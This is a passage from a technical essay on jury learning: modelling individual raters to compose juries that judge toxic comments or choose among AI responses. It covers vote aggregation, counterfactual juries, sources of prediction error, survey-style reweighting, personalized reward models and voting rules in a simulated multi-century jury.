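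The same paper gives a family of rules with one adjustable number, α. When α is 0, the rule is a plain average. As α rises, the least satisfied jurors count for more, and in the limit the least satisfied juror decides alone. In the table's jury, that juror is the liberal, at 2.2. A platform using this extreme rule would hide any comment that even one of its twelve jurors scored 1 or higher.

Votes are also less stable than averages when jurors change. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, studied how people's ratings are used to rank AI systems. They argue that if even one item's majority label depends on a single vote, dropping raters at random can flip the label and change the ranking. They trace this to the hard cut-off. If a juror's score rises from 0.99 to 1.01, that juror's vote flips, but the average of twelve jurors moves by less than 0.002. Their remedy gives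 partial credit based on each rater's estimated reliability, so, like Dawid and Skene's procedure, it assumes each item has a true answer.

Another problem with votes is that a rater gives whole numbers, but the model predicts something close to the average of what that rater might give. Suppose two jurors both have a predicted score of 0.9. One would give the comment a 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise a 0, while the other would usually give it a 0 but sometimes a 3. If a score of 1 or more counts as a "toxic" vote, the first juror would almost certainly vote "toxic" and the second probably wouldn't, but comparing their predicted scores with the cut-off records both as "not toxic". A platform that wants votes would do better to train the model on yes-or-no labels and add up the predicted probabilities. Averaging the jurors' scores avoids this problem, because the mean of twelve accurate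 expected scores is an accurate expected mean.

Twelve jurors can also tie. If each is equally likely to vote either way, 23% of juries split six to six, so a platform that counts votes needs a rule for ties. Voting rules that rank several options matter mainly when a jury has to choose among AI responses.

### Juries that depend on the comment

A platform may want different people to judge different comments. Gordon and colleagues use the term "conditional jury" for a jury whose composition depends on the item. They compare it to academic peer review, where an editor picks reviewers to suit each paper. Their sample program keeps six seats fixed and fills the other six according to the text. Those six go to women if a tweet contains "#metoo" and to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". In another example, a news-sharing site reserves four seats for the group that the news category concerns.

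Keyword rules like these are crude. A tweet that insults women without using the hashtag gets no extra women on its jury. A tweet with both hashtags gets six women but no extra Black jurors, because the program stops at the first match. Users would also have some control over who judges their tweets, since they choose their own hashtags.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, automated the choice, using the same toxicity ratings as Gordon and colleagues. They give two reasons to avoid choosing by hand. The person composing the jury may not recognise whom a comment targets, and may pick jurors who will confirm that person's own opinion. Their system works as follows:

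1. A language model, trained on posts labeled with the groups they target, writes down the groups that a new comment might harm.
2. A program matches these names against the raters' descriptions of themselves.
3. A second model predicts how the matching raters would score the comment.

To check the first step, the researchers labeled 100 comments by hand. The model's list of groups was exactly right for 58% of the comments and at least partly right for 81%. Of the groups it missed, a third were targeted because of race and 23% because of religion.

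In predicting the targeted group's average score, the full system had a mean absolute error of 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that ignores who is rating. But the researchers measured this on raters from the groups the model itself had picked, so the 0.59 doesn't account for mistakes in picking the groups. A platform that relied on the system would convene a jury based on an incomplete or mistaken list of targeted groups for about four comments in ten. That error rate is high if the jury's verdict is final. It matters less if, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest, the platform uses the system only to find comments where the targeted group seems to disagree with the majority, and sends those to human moderators.

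They also point out that no matching rule can settle how to divide the seats when a comment sets two groups against each other, for instance by saying that members of one harm the other. Both groups then have a claim to the seats, so somebody has to decide the split.

Developers have also built conditional juries of language models. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), the system predicts how reliable each available model will be on a given text, selects the most reliable ones, and weights their scores in proportion to their predicted reliability. Three judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would get weights of 45%, 30% and 25%. Unlike the "#metoo" rule, which selects jurors affected by the issue, this method selects jurors likely to be right.

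### Seats for people who judge alike

A jury's seats can be assigned by any recorded trait, not just demographic group. When Fleisig and colleagues trained their rating model on one survey answer at a time, the most useful answer was whether the rater considers toxic posts a problem, just ahead of race. A platform could reserve seats for people with each view on that question.

A jury could also give seats to clusters of raters that a program finds in the ratings, like those that Belay and colleagues built from raters' agreement with each other. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, clustered raters with a method that works even if no two raters judged the same items, so it can be used on sparse data. A language model reads a rater's past ratings and writes a short description of the values they suggest. From 100 such descriptions, the program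 picks a handful that together best predict everyone's ratings, then assigns each rater to the one that fits best.

Clusters predicted the ratings of new raters better than the best demographic grouping of a similar size. For the chatbot conversations in DICES-990, two clusters preserved 60% of the useful information about raters, and eight did about as well as giving each rater a separate description. On the toxicity data, clusters preserved far less, but at least 20%. Either the method failed to find the right clusters there or opinions about toxicity don't fall into a few groups, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which.

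The weight formula works for clusters as it does for any other group. Clusters suit someone who wants a jury to contain every common way of judging, but they are less suited to a promise of representation. A forum for women that filled its jury from two clusters could end up with ten men, and its members might not accept that the jury represents them, even if it includes people who judge as they do.

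### The smallest change that reverses the verdict

After a verdict, a user may reasonably ask how different the jury would have had to be to decide the other way. Gordon and colleagues call the answer a counterfactual jury. Let pₖ be the number of seats that group k holds now and pₖ* the number it would hold on the new jury. If the present verdict is "not toxic", the search is for the pₖ* that minimise

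Σₖ (pₖ − pₖ*)²

under three conditions:

- The new seats still add up to 12, so Σₖ pₖ* = 12.
- The new jury's average is above the cut-off, so (1/12) × Σₖ pₖ* qₖ > 1.
- Every pₖ* is a whole number, zero or more.

Suppose eight seats belong to a group with an average predicted score of 0.6 and four to a group with an average of 1.6. The jury's expected average is (8 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.6) / 12 = 0.93, or "not toxic". Moving one seat to the stricter group gives (7 × 0.6 + 5 × 1.6) / 12 = 1.02, or "toxic", so the counterfactual jury has seven seats from the first group and five from the second. If the groups' averages were 0.3 and 1.2 instead, six seats would have to move to change the verdict, and it would be much harder to dispute the verdict by objecting to the jury's composition.

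The first of these verdicts was close even before the seat moved. If the averages of individual juries have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 37% of the original juries would have said "toxic", compared with 53% of the new ones. The verdict reversed because this share rose by 16 percentage points, crossing 50%.

Gordon and colleagues call this a quadratic program that convex optimisation can solve, but that is true only if seats can be split. Because seats must be whole, it is an integer problem, and rounding the fractional solution can fail to change the verdict. If the second group's average were 1.7, the original jury would be at 0.97, and moving 0.36 of a seat would be just enough to bring it to 1. That rounds to moving no seats, which leaves the verdict unchanged. The problem is small enough to solve by trying every composition. Twelve seats can be shared among five groups in 1,820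 ways and among ten groups in 293,930, which a computer can check almost at once.

If no group has an average predicted score above 1, no division of the seats among those groups can produce an expected average above 1.

Because the differences are squared, the "minimal" jury can also replace more people than necessary when there are six or more groups. Moving two seats from one group to another changes two of the numbers by 2 each, which adds 4 + 4 = 8 to the sum. Taking one seat from each of three groups and giving one to each of three others moves three seats but adds only 6. Minimising the sum of the absolute differences instead gives the fewest changed seats.

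The search can also run over individual raters, so that each pₖ refers to one person. Replacing one juror with another then always counts as a change of 2, and the quickest way to reverse a "not toxic" verdict is to replace the most lenient juror with the strictest rater in the pool. In the example with eight and four seats, replacing one juror at 0.6 with a rater at 3 raises the average from 0.93 to 1.13. A pool of 17,280 people nearly always includes a rater that strict, so such a reversal is weak evidence that the verdict was in doubt. The search over groups is more informative, because a group's average is less extreme than the rating of its strictest member.

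## How reliable a composed jury's verdict is

A platform acts on a jury's combined score, so Gordon and colleagues tested whole panels as well as single raters. They used 550 comments, each rated by ten people. For each comment, they averaged the ten real scores, averaged the model's predictions for the same ten people, and compared the two. The mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.27 points, against 0.41 for an ordinary classifier. No comment had the twelve ratings of a full jury, so they consider 0.27 a slightly pessimistic estimate of a full jury's error.

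The error in a jury's predicted average is less than half the 0.61 for single raters, because predictions that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. It still matters near the cut-off of 1. If errors follow a bell curve and the model predicts that ten people will average 0.8, their real average will be 1 or more about 28% of the time, and the verdict "not toxic" will be wrong.

Gordon and colleagues attribute the gain over the classifier to knowing who the raters were, since each person strongly affects an average of ten ratings. That probably explains only part of the gain. By the earlier estimate, jury learning reduces the average squared error for one person by 0.69. If all of that reduction came from differences between randomly assigned raters, the reduction for an average of ten would be a tenth as large, enough to lower the classifier's MAE from 0.41 to about 0.35. The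 rest of the improvement may come from training on individual ratings instead of aggregated labels.

Each of these panels consisted of the ten people who happened to rate the comment, and the model predicted those ten people's votes. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model would do as well for a jury deliberately composed with six LGBTQ+ seats, or whether the LGBTQ+ raters in the pool judge comments as LGBTQ+ people elsewhere do.

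### Three errors in one verdict

Suppose a forum wants to know what women in general would think of a comment, and fills a jury with women from the rater pool. The predicted verdict can be wrong in three ways:

- Sampling error: the women on the jury happen to be stricter or more lenient than women in general.
- Individual prediction error: the model puts one juror too high and another too low, for unrelated reasons.
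- Shared prediction error: the model puts nearly all of them too low, perhaps because the comment contains an insult that was absent from the training data.

Let σ² be the variance of opinions within the group, τ² the variance of the individual prediction errors and δ² the variance of the shared ones. If the three are unrelated, a jury of n people has an expected squared error of

σ²/n + τ²/n + δ²

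A larger jury reduces the first two terms but leaves δ² as it is.

Gordon and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the shared error's size. If the ten jurors' prediction errors were all unrelated, averaging would reduce the MAE from 0.61 to 0.61/√10, or 0.19. The actual MAE was 0.27. If these comments were about as hard to predict as those in the main test, that implies a shared error with a standard deviation of about 0.25 points and individual errors of about 0.72. The table also assumes a spread of opinion of one point, and all its entries are standard deviations.

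| Jurors | Sampling error | Individual prediction error | Shared prediction error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 120 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1,200 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The share of sampled juries on each side of the cut-off doesn't reflect the shared error, because every jury uses the same predictions. With 120 seats and a predicted average of 1.3, nearly all sampled juries would reach a "toxic" verdict. With a shared error of 0.25, there would still be about a 12% chance that the real average was below the cut-off of 1.

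### How borrowing pulls a small group towards the majority

Partial pooling can produce a shared error by itself. Suppose the pool has 100 raters from a small religious group and 900 others. On average, the small group would rate a comment mocking its religion 1.6 and the others would rate it 0.5, so the pool's average is 0.61. Because the model has few ratings from each person, its estimate for each rater gives two-thirds of the weight to that person's own tendency and one-third to the pool's average.

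| | Real average | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|
| Small group | 1.60 | 1.27 |
| Everyone else | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Jury with half its seats for each | 1.05 | 0.90 |

The real jury would call the comment "toxic", but the predicted one calls it "not toxic". The small group has half the seats, but its predicted votes have moved towards the majority's. Drawing more juries would only narrow the uncertainty around the 0.90.

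Jury learning's network can predict a rater's judgments mostly from those of raters who judge similarly, which does less harm if about twenty ratings are enough to identify those similar raters. Gordon and colleagues still warn that the network may erase unusual perspectives, especially in small groups, while practitioners believe they have accounted for them.

The published MAEs for each group can't rule this out, because MAE doesn't measure the direction of an error. A group whose predictions are 0.6 too high half the time and 0.6 too low the other half has the same MAE as one whose predictions are always 0.6 too low. Averaged over a large jury, the first group's errors cancel out, while the second group's remain. Developers could check for this by reporting each group's average error with its sign, with a separate figure for comments about that group. For a group as small as the 54 Hispanic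 conservative men in the test set, even the average over all comments would have a standard error of about 0.1 points.

### The effective number of raters

Reserving seats for a small group also increases sampling error, because it puts a lot of weight on few people. Suppose rater j has weight wⱼ, the weights sum to 1, and each rater's score varies independently with variance σ². The variance of the weighted average is then

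Σⱼ wⱼ² σ² = σ² Σⱼ wⱼ²

An equally weighted average of n people has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

n_eff = 1 / Σⱼ wⱼ²

Take the pool of 900 and 100 again, with half the weight on each group. Each of the 900 has a weight of 0.5/900 and each of the 100 has a weight of 0.5/100, so

Σⱼ wⱼ² = 0.25/900 + 0.25/100 = 0.00278

and n_eff is 360. The 1,000 raters are as precise as 360 equally weighted ones. Recruiting a million more people for the large group would raise the figure only to about 400, while another 100 from the small group would raise it to about 655.

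In the toxicity data, a jury that gives six of its twelve seats to LGBTQ+ raters still has an effective number of about 9,300 raters, because that group has about 2,765 members. Giving those six seats to a group of 54 would reduce the effective number to about 215. In DICES-350, if the 23 Black raters held half the seats, the 104 raters would give only as much precision as 72 equally weighted raters.

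The effective number describes the whole pool under a given jury composition, so it applies to the long-run average of many juries. A single jury of twelve is at most as precise as twelve people. The formula also covers only sampling error, so a pool with an effective number of 9,300 can have the same shared prediction error as one with 360.

### Drawing the same people again

Suppose a group has 20 raters and six seats on each jury. Assuming the same one-point spread of opinion, the standard error of the average for the wider group is 1/√20, or 0.22 points, however many juries the system draws. A hundred juries use 600 predicted votes from this group, and a program that treated them as votes from 600 different people would wrongly put the standard error at 0.04 points. Drawing more juries gives a more precise average of the 20 raters' predicted scores, but no more information about people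 who weren't recruited.

The mistake gets worse when the same raters judge many comments, because a strict rater is strict about all of them. If raters' severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, six people who fill a group's seats on every jury will typically be about 0.2 points too strict or too lenient as a group, and the platform would repeat that mistake on every comment.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested how reusing raters across conversations affects a comparison of two AI models. They simulated one model that answers as real raters do and a worse one with 30% of its answers randomly altered. They then calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference in quality at least this large if the models were equally good. With 5,000 ratings resampled from DICES-350, the p-value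 for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation. It rose to 0.045, much closer to the usual limit of 0.05, when they kept the same raters across all the conversations.

The toxicity data showed a larger effect, because each group of raters had judged a batch of twenty comments. When Pandita and colleagues resampled whole batches, the number of ratings they needed to find a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. They acknowledge that repeatedly drawing from a limited pool is a poor substitute for recruiting more raters.

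A simulation can avoid the problem by generating new raters for each jury. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) generates 30 per jury and estimates each one's preferences from 20 choices. The spread between these juries therefore includes error from estimating preferences as well as chance variation in who is on the jury. Jury learning would need new annotators and a retrained model to do the same.

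### Weighting a pool like a poll

Survey researchers have long had to draw conclusions about a population from a sample that doesn't match it. Their basic remedy is post-stratification, in which they divide people into groups and weight each person in group s by

Pₛ / Sₛ

Here Pₛ is the group's share of the population and Sₛ its share of the sample. If half the population but only a third of the sample is over 50, each older person gets a weight of 1.5 and each younger one 0.75.

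A jury does the same thing if its seats match the population's shares. Each of the Nₛ raters in group s then has a weight of Pₛ/Nₛ, which is the survey weight divided by the size of the pool. A forum could survey its own members and set the seats accordingly. This often reduces precision only slightly. If 60% of a community were white, reweighting the toxicity pool from 71% white to 60% would reduce the effective number of raters from 17,280 to about 16,300.

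Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied this idea to training data. They simulated a population in which half the people were less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and half were more likely. In one unbalanced dataset, each of 3,000 tweets had six ratings from the lenient half and three from the strict half. They corrected the imbalance by copying each strict rating once, then trained a classifier on the result.

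With the copies, the classifier's predicted probabilities of offensiveness matched the true share of people who objected about as closely as those of a classifier trained on balanced data. Without them, the predictions moved further from the true share as the two halves differed more. The F1 score, which counts only yes-or-no decisions, hardly changed, which makes sense if most tweets are far from the cut-off, where a modest change in the balance of raters alters the predicted probability but not the decision. For hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels, copying brought no clear benefit on the full test set but looked more promising on tweets that divided raters almost evenly.

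Copying ratings doesn't add people, so each tweet in the corrected data has twelve ratings from only nine people, and its effective number of raters falls slightly, to eight. The simulation also assumes that the strict raters in the data are typical of strict people in the population, which a real platform can't take for granted. Crowd workers who spend all day online may be more used to insults than other people of the same age and gender. If they are, then even when a jury has the correct share of older women, those women will be more used to insults than older women in general.

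Post-stratification also needs enough people in every group. Many of the 23,040 possible combinations of survey answers in the toxicity data would be empty. A method that Gelman and Little described in 1997, multilevel regression with post-stratification, gets around this in two steps:

1. A multilevel regression estimates the average opinion for each combination of traits, borrowing from similar combinations where there are few people or none.
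2. The researcher weights each estimate by the number of people in the population with that combination.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted regressions of this kind to the DICES ratings. They found that gender and ethnicity interact, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women, so adding up their separate effects would miss part of the pattern. The 252 raters included ten Indigenous people, who appeared especially sensitive to how harmful a conversation was. Weighting such estimates by census counts would extend them to a country's population, but the estimate for Indigenous people would still depend on those ten raters and on patterns the model estimated from the others.

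Jury learning resembles this method, but it predicts the ratings of individual raters instead of types of people, and whoever composes the jury chooses the weights. Both methods can correct for the traits that the survey recorded, and both risk pulling the estimates for small groups towards those for everyone else.

### Checking a predicted jury against real votes

When many people have rated the same item, researchers can count real votes and so separate the effect of changing the jury from the model's errors. In one DICES conversation that Homan and colleagues discuss, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including about 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 white raters. A jury with six seats for each group would average 53% "unsafe" votes and one with eight white and four Black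 members would average 47%, so the composition changes the typical verdict here even though no votes are predicted.

The 53% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a jury split evenly between Black and white Americans could easily reach the opposite verdict if it were drawn from a new sample. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation to illustrate disagreement, and most conversations probably divide the two groups less.

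A full test would work like this:

1. Hide every rating of, say, 70 of the 350 conversations, and train the model on the rest. To imitate the toxicity data, use only about twenty ratings per person, since a rater with 280 is much easier to predict.
2. For each hidden conversation, count the verdict of the whole pool, V.
3. Compose a jury, and count its real verdict, R, from the recorded votes.
4. Have the model predict the same jurors' votes, and calculate the predicted verdict, P.
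5. Repeat this for many compositions and conversations, keeping the sign of each difference.

The total change from the pool's verdict then splits into two parts:

P − V = (R − V) + (P − R)

R − V is the effect of composition, and P − R is the prediction error. Suppose 40% of the whole pool call a reply unsafe (V), 55% of the composed jury would actually do so (R), and the model predicts 47% (P). Composition raises the share by 15 points, but the model predicts a rise of only 7, so it wrongly predicts that most jurors would not call the reply unsafe. If P − R shrinks towards zero as the jury grows, the errors are mostly about individual annotators. If it stays at −8 points whenever one group has many seats, the model is making a shared error about that group's members.

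No published study appears to have made this comparison for composed juries, although several have done parts of it. *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark for language models that judge serial drama, covers the composition half of the test on a small scale. Five people judged each of its 135 pairs, so the verdicts of all ten possible three-person panels can be counted exactly. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* models each DICES rater separately but does not test composed verdicts.

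That work also found that some DICES raters called conversations unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Some recorded votes therefore reflect misunderstandings of the task, and a model that reproduces those votes would look accurate in the test.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a language model can replace one human in a panel of three. A model passes if the panel's agreement, corrected for chance, doesn't fall by more than a small margin. On DICES-350, the human panels scored 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ten of the eleven language models lowered the score, to between 0.06 and 0.16. In the paper's simulations, a model that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, even though it ignored the smaller one. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend running the test separately for each group if the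 model is supposed to represent all of them, and the same applies to a test of juries.

Researchers could also use the recorded votes to test how well a group's jurors represent members the model has never seen. They would keep half of the group out of both the training data and the jury, then compare the jury's predicted verdict with the real votes of that half. DICES-350 is almost too small for this test, because splitting its 23 Black raters into groups of 12 and 11 would typically produce a gap of about 19 percentage points between them on a divisive conversation, even with perfect predictions.

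## Using predicted raters to choose among AI responses

In the examples so far, jurors have judged existing text, such as a posted comment or a recorded chatbot reply. A jury can also choose which response a user sees when a language model writes ten responses to one question. The jurors then have to rank the responses instead of passing or failing a single one, which changes both the rating data and how votes are counted.

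### Comparing two responses

Developers usually collect preference comparisons for this purpose, in which a person sees two or more responses to the same prompt and picks the best. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training chatbots on people's preferences, uses this kind of data. In PRISM, a public dataset, 1,500 participants from 75 countries held 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) quotes one comparison in which a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and the person preferred GPT-4's answer, Cyril Ramaphosa.

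How users are asked to rate responses affects how much a developer learns. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM's participants scored responses from 1 to 100, while users in another dataset, Community Alignment, only picked their favourite of four. Scoring four responses gives six ordered pairs, but picking a favourite gives only three, because the user doesn't rank the other three responses.

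To turn choices into scores, most developers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every response a has a hidden score r(a), called its reward, and the probability that somebody prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A response whose reward is one point higher has a 73% probability, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% probability. A reward model is a network that computes the reward r from the text and is trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

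In a choice between two responses, only the difference between their rewards matters, so a rater's strictness cancels out. Someone who scores everything half a point lower than other people makes the same choices. Learning who is strict probably helped jury learning, but it doesn't help here. A personal reward model improves on a shared one only if it learns what each person likes.

Developers usually train one reward model on everybody's choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a case where 51% of users prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Always giving the first response disappoints 49% of users every time, while giving each response in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time. The paper proposes a reward model that adapts to each user, so that each gets the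 response they prefer. When many people will read the same response, such as an assistant's public reply in a forum, a jury can't give each reader their preferred response, but it can use the same personalized reward models to decide whose preferences count.

### A few shared functions and a short list of weights

A separate reward model for every rater would need far more comparisons than most people will ever make. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a low-rank model instead. It has K shared reward functions, R₁ to R_K, and gives rater j a list of K weights, wⱼ. The rater's personal reward for response y to prompt x is

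rⱼ(x, y) = wⱼ · R(x, y) = wⱼ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wⱼₖR_K(x, y)

The weights work like a very short rater embedding. Suppose there are two shared functions, one for detail and one for caution. A long response scores 2 for detail and 0 for caution, and a shorter one with a warning scores 0.5 and 1. A rater with weights of 0.8 for detail and 0.2 for caution gives the long response a reward of 1.6 and the shorter one 0.6, and so prefers the long one with a probability of 73%. If the weights are swapped, the rewards are 0.4 and 0.9, and the probability falls to 38%.

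In practice, researchers learn the functions instead of naming them. Bose and colleagues start from an existing reward model that turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, then learn the shared functions and all the raters' weights together from the comparisons. For a new rater, they keep the functions fixed and fit only that rater's weights, which is a small, well-behaved regression problem.

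A few comparisons can be enough to estimate a rater's weights if the responses differ a lot on the functions being weighted. Suppose a rater gives two functions weights of w and 1 − w, and one response is 2 points better than the other on the first function and 2 points worse on the second. The rater picks that response with a probability of 77% if w is 0.8 and 23% if w is 0.2, so each choice gives a lot of information about w. After twenty such comparisons, the standard error of w is about 0.11 for a rater whose w is near 0.5. If the responses differ by only half a point each way, the probabilities are 57% and 43%, and the standard error after twenty comparisons is 0.45, almost half of the possible range.

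The choice of questions matters as much as their number. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) pick each new question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the person's weights. In their tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way predicted preferences as accurately as more than 40 chosen at random.

### Tests on real raters

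Bose and colleagues tested their model on 1,286 PRISM participants. They learned the shared functions from half of the participants, then fitted weights for each of the others from about four comparisons. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that each model predicted correctly. PAL, an earlier method, places each rater at a point in a shared space.

| Model | Raters used in training | New raters |
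|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 |
| Low-rank model | 71.0 | 71.0 |

A ten-point gain for new raters is surprisingly large for four comparisons. By the calculation above, even four ideal questions would leave a standard error of 0.25 in a single weight. The baseline may also be slightly weak. *PEBS* (2026) trained a larger part of a language model on PRISM, with one reward for everyone, and the model correctly predicted 64.0% of choices by people outside its training data. The two studies split the data differently, but about seven points may be a fairer estimate of the gain.

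The gain was smaller on a second dataset, in which people chose between summaries of Reddit posts. With 150 comparisons from each of 20 training raters and 50 from each new rater, the low-rank model predicted 66.7% of new raters' choices, compared with 64.3% for the shared model. The 20 training raters supplied 3,000 comparisons, slightly more than the roughly 2,500 from PRISM's 643 training raters.

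Barreto and colleagues offer a possible reason. They prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. For m raters who make n comparisons each, the main part of the bound is proportional to

√(A/(mn) + B/m)

A measures how much the error varies from one comparison to the next for the same rater, and B measures how much the average error varies between raters. Collecting more comparisons per person shrinks only the A term. If A and B are equal, the bound for 20 raters with 150 comparisons each is about five times as large as for 643 raters with four each. The tasks also differ, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that a team building a jury pool should recruit many raters before collecting more comparisons from each.

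Shenfeld and colleagues tested their version on 28 volunteers, who each chose between two responses to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices were used to set the person's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer compared GPT-4o's ordinary response with one adapted to those weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). That is a good result, especially since the shared functions came from language models simulating users. However, the responses were adapted to each person's own preferences, and nobody had to accept a group's choice.

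These results are modest but better than those of shared reward models on personal taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that leading reward models have difficulty predicting individual preferences. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), newly trained reward models reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised responses, similar to that of strong language models used as judges.

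### A jury from three centuries

In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Rachel Freedman of the University of California, Berkeley, uses low-rank reward models as jurors. Her concern is that an AI system may keep the values of the people who trained it long after society has moved on. She imagines a system built in 1956 and still enforcing the values of its makers today. Her method has three stages:

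1. Learn the shared reward functions, and each rater's weights, from a large set of comparisons.
2. For each prompt, have the language model write several candidate responses. Each juror's personal reward model ranks them all, and a voting rule picks the response that the user gets.
3. Some time later, put a small selection of the original questions to new people. Fit their weights with the shared functions frozen, and add them to the pool of possible jurors.

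The third stage takes little compute because each new juror adds only K numbers. The pool can change every year without anyone retraining the language model or the shared functions.

Freedman simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries rather than polling real people. Instead of learning shared functions, she used six moral dimensions from a psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. She set each century's typical weights on these dimensions by hand. Three-quarters of the 16th-century raters and half of the 20th-century raters were traditionalists, while 70% of the 21st-century raters were progressives. Claude Opus 5, a language model, wrote all the candidate responses, and two fresh copies of it scored each response from −2 to 2 on every dimension.

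Each simulated rater made 20 comparisons, from which Freedman estimated the rater's weights. The estimated and true rankings agreed on 91% of pairs of new responses for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. So 20 random comparisons are enough to estimate six weights fairly well when raters choose exactly according to the six functions, as the simulated raters did but real raters don't.

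### How the voting rule changes the winner

Each jury had 30 members, either all from one century or ten from each of three centuries. Freedman drew each jury 200 times and applied four voting rules to its rankings. One question was whether women should have the same legal and political rights as men. The rewards below are for three of the ten candidate responses and follow from the typical weights she gave each kind of rater.

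| Response | 16th-century traditionalist | 20th-century liberal | 21st-century progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: No, heaven set men over women | 7.2 | −1.0 | −3.6 |
| 8: Extend the vote to women in lawful steps | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 3: Yes, the very same rights | −4.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 |

Response 8 is a compromise. The traditionalist and the progressive each rank it second, and it is hardly anyone's worst option. Suppose a mixed jury of 30 ranks the three responses like this (the numbers of jurors are invented):

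| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 |

- Plurality counts first choices, so response 6 wins with 13 votes.
- Instant runoff removes the response with the fewest first choices, here 8, and passes its five votes to those jurors' next choices. Response 6 then beats response 3 by 16 to 14.
- Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. Response 8 wins with 35 points, against 29 for response 6 and 26 for response 3.
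- Copeland's method holds a separate majority vote on every pair. Response 8 wins both of its contests, 17 to 13 against response 6 and 18 to 12 against response 3.

The simulated mixed juries split the same way. Response 6, which opposes equal rights, won 55% of the draws under plurality and 67% under instant runoff. Response 8, which supports votes for women, won 66% under both Borda count and Copeland's method. The 30 people and their predicted preferences were the same under all four rules, so only the choice of rule changed which response usually won.

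Freedman prefers instant runoff because language models often produce several near-copies of one answer. If response 6 appeared in three versions, its 13 supporters might split 5, 4 and 4, and response 3 would win under plurality with 12. Instant runoff would eliminate the two versions with 4 votes and transfer those votes to the first. But it can eliminate a compromise response that a majority prefers to each of its rivals, as it does in the example.

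Across three questions, the four voting rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of the nine cases where all the jurors came from one century, but in only one of the three cases with a mixed jury. In both single-century exceptions and in the mixed jury's vote on marriage, the rival winners gave the same answer for slightly different reasons. The rules picked responses that a user would regard as different answers only in the mixed jury's vote on women's rights. Three questions are too few to say how often that would happen.

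The four rules agreed on a mixed jury in only one case, where they all selected a response in favour of trying and punishing witches. The simulated 20th-century juries also chose that response most often, which is odd because real people in the 20th century mostly rejected witch trials. They did so because they didn't believe in witches, and no weight on authority or purity can express that. If values change because beliefs change, refitting the weights of frozen functions may not be enough to capture the change.

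### How far a jury can lag behind

Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury's values can be from the population's. She treats each person's weights as a direction, because doubling all the weights doesn't change the ranking. The distance between two directions runs from 0 to 2. The distance between a jury and a population is roughly the average distance the jurors' directions would have to move to match the population's.

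Suppose a platform recruits new raters every year and keeps those from the last ω years on the jury. If the population's values move by at most δ a year, then

distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

- Estimation error is the average gap between a juror's true direction and the one inferred from a few comparisons.
- Sampling error comes from having a limited number of jurors.
- The last term is staleness, because the older jurors answered when values were different.

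If the window is five years, with 100 new raters a year and a drift of at most 0.05 a year, staleness is at most 4 × 0.05 / 2 = 0.10. With an estimation error of 0.30 and a sampling error of 0.15, the jury is at most 0.55 away from the population. Keeping only the latest year's raters removes the staleness but leaves 100 jurors instead of 500. With six functions, sampling error is roughly inversely proportional to the fifth root of the number of jurors, so it would rise only to about 0.21, and the total bound would fall to 0.51.

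In this example the largest term is estimation error. Recruiting more people doesn't reduce it, so the platform would have to ask each juror more or better questions. The bound also measures only values that the shared functions can express, so it would not reflect the loss of belief in witches. Even a small distance can reverse a close vote.

### Matching disagreement without knowing who disagreed

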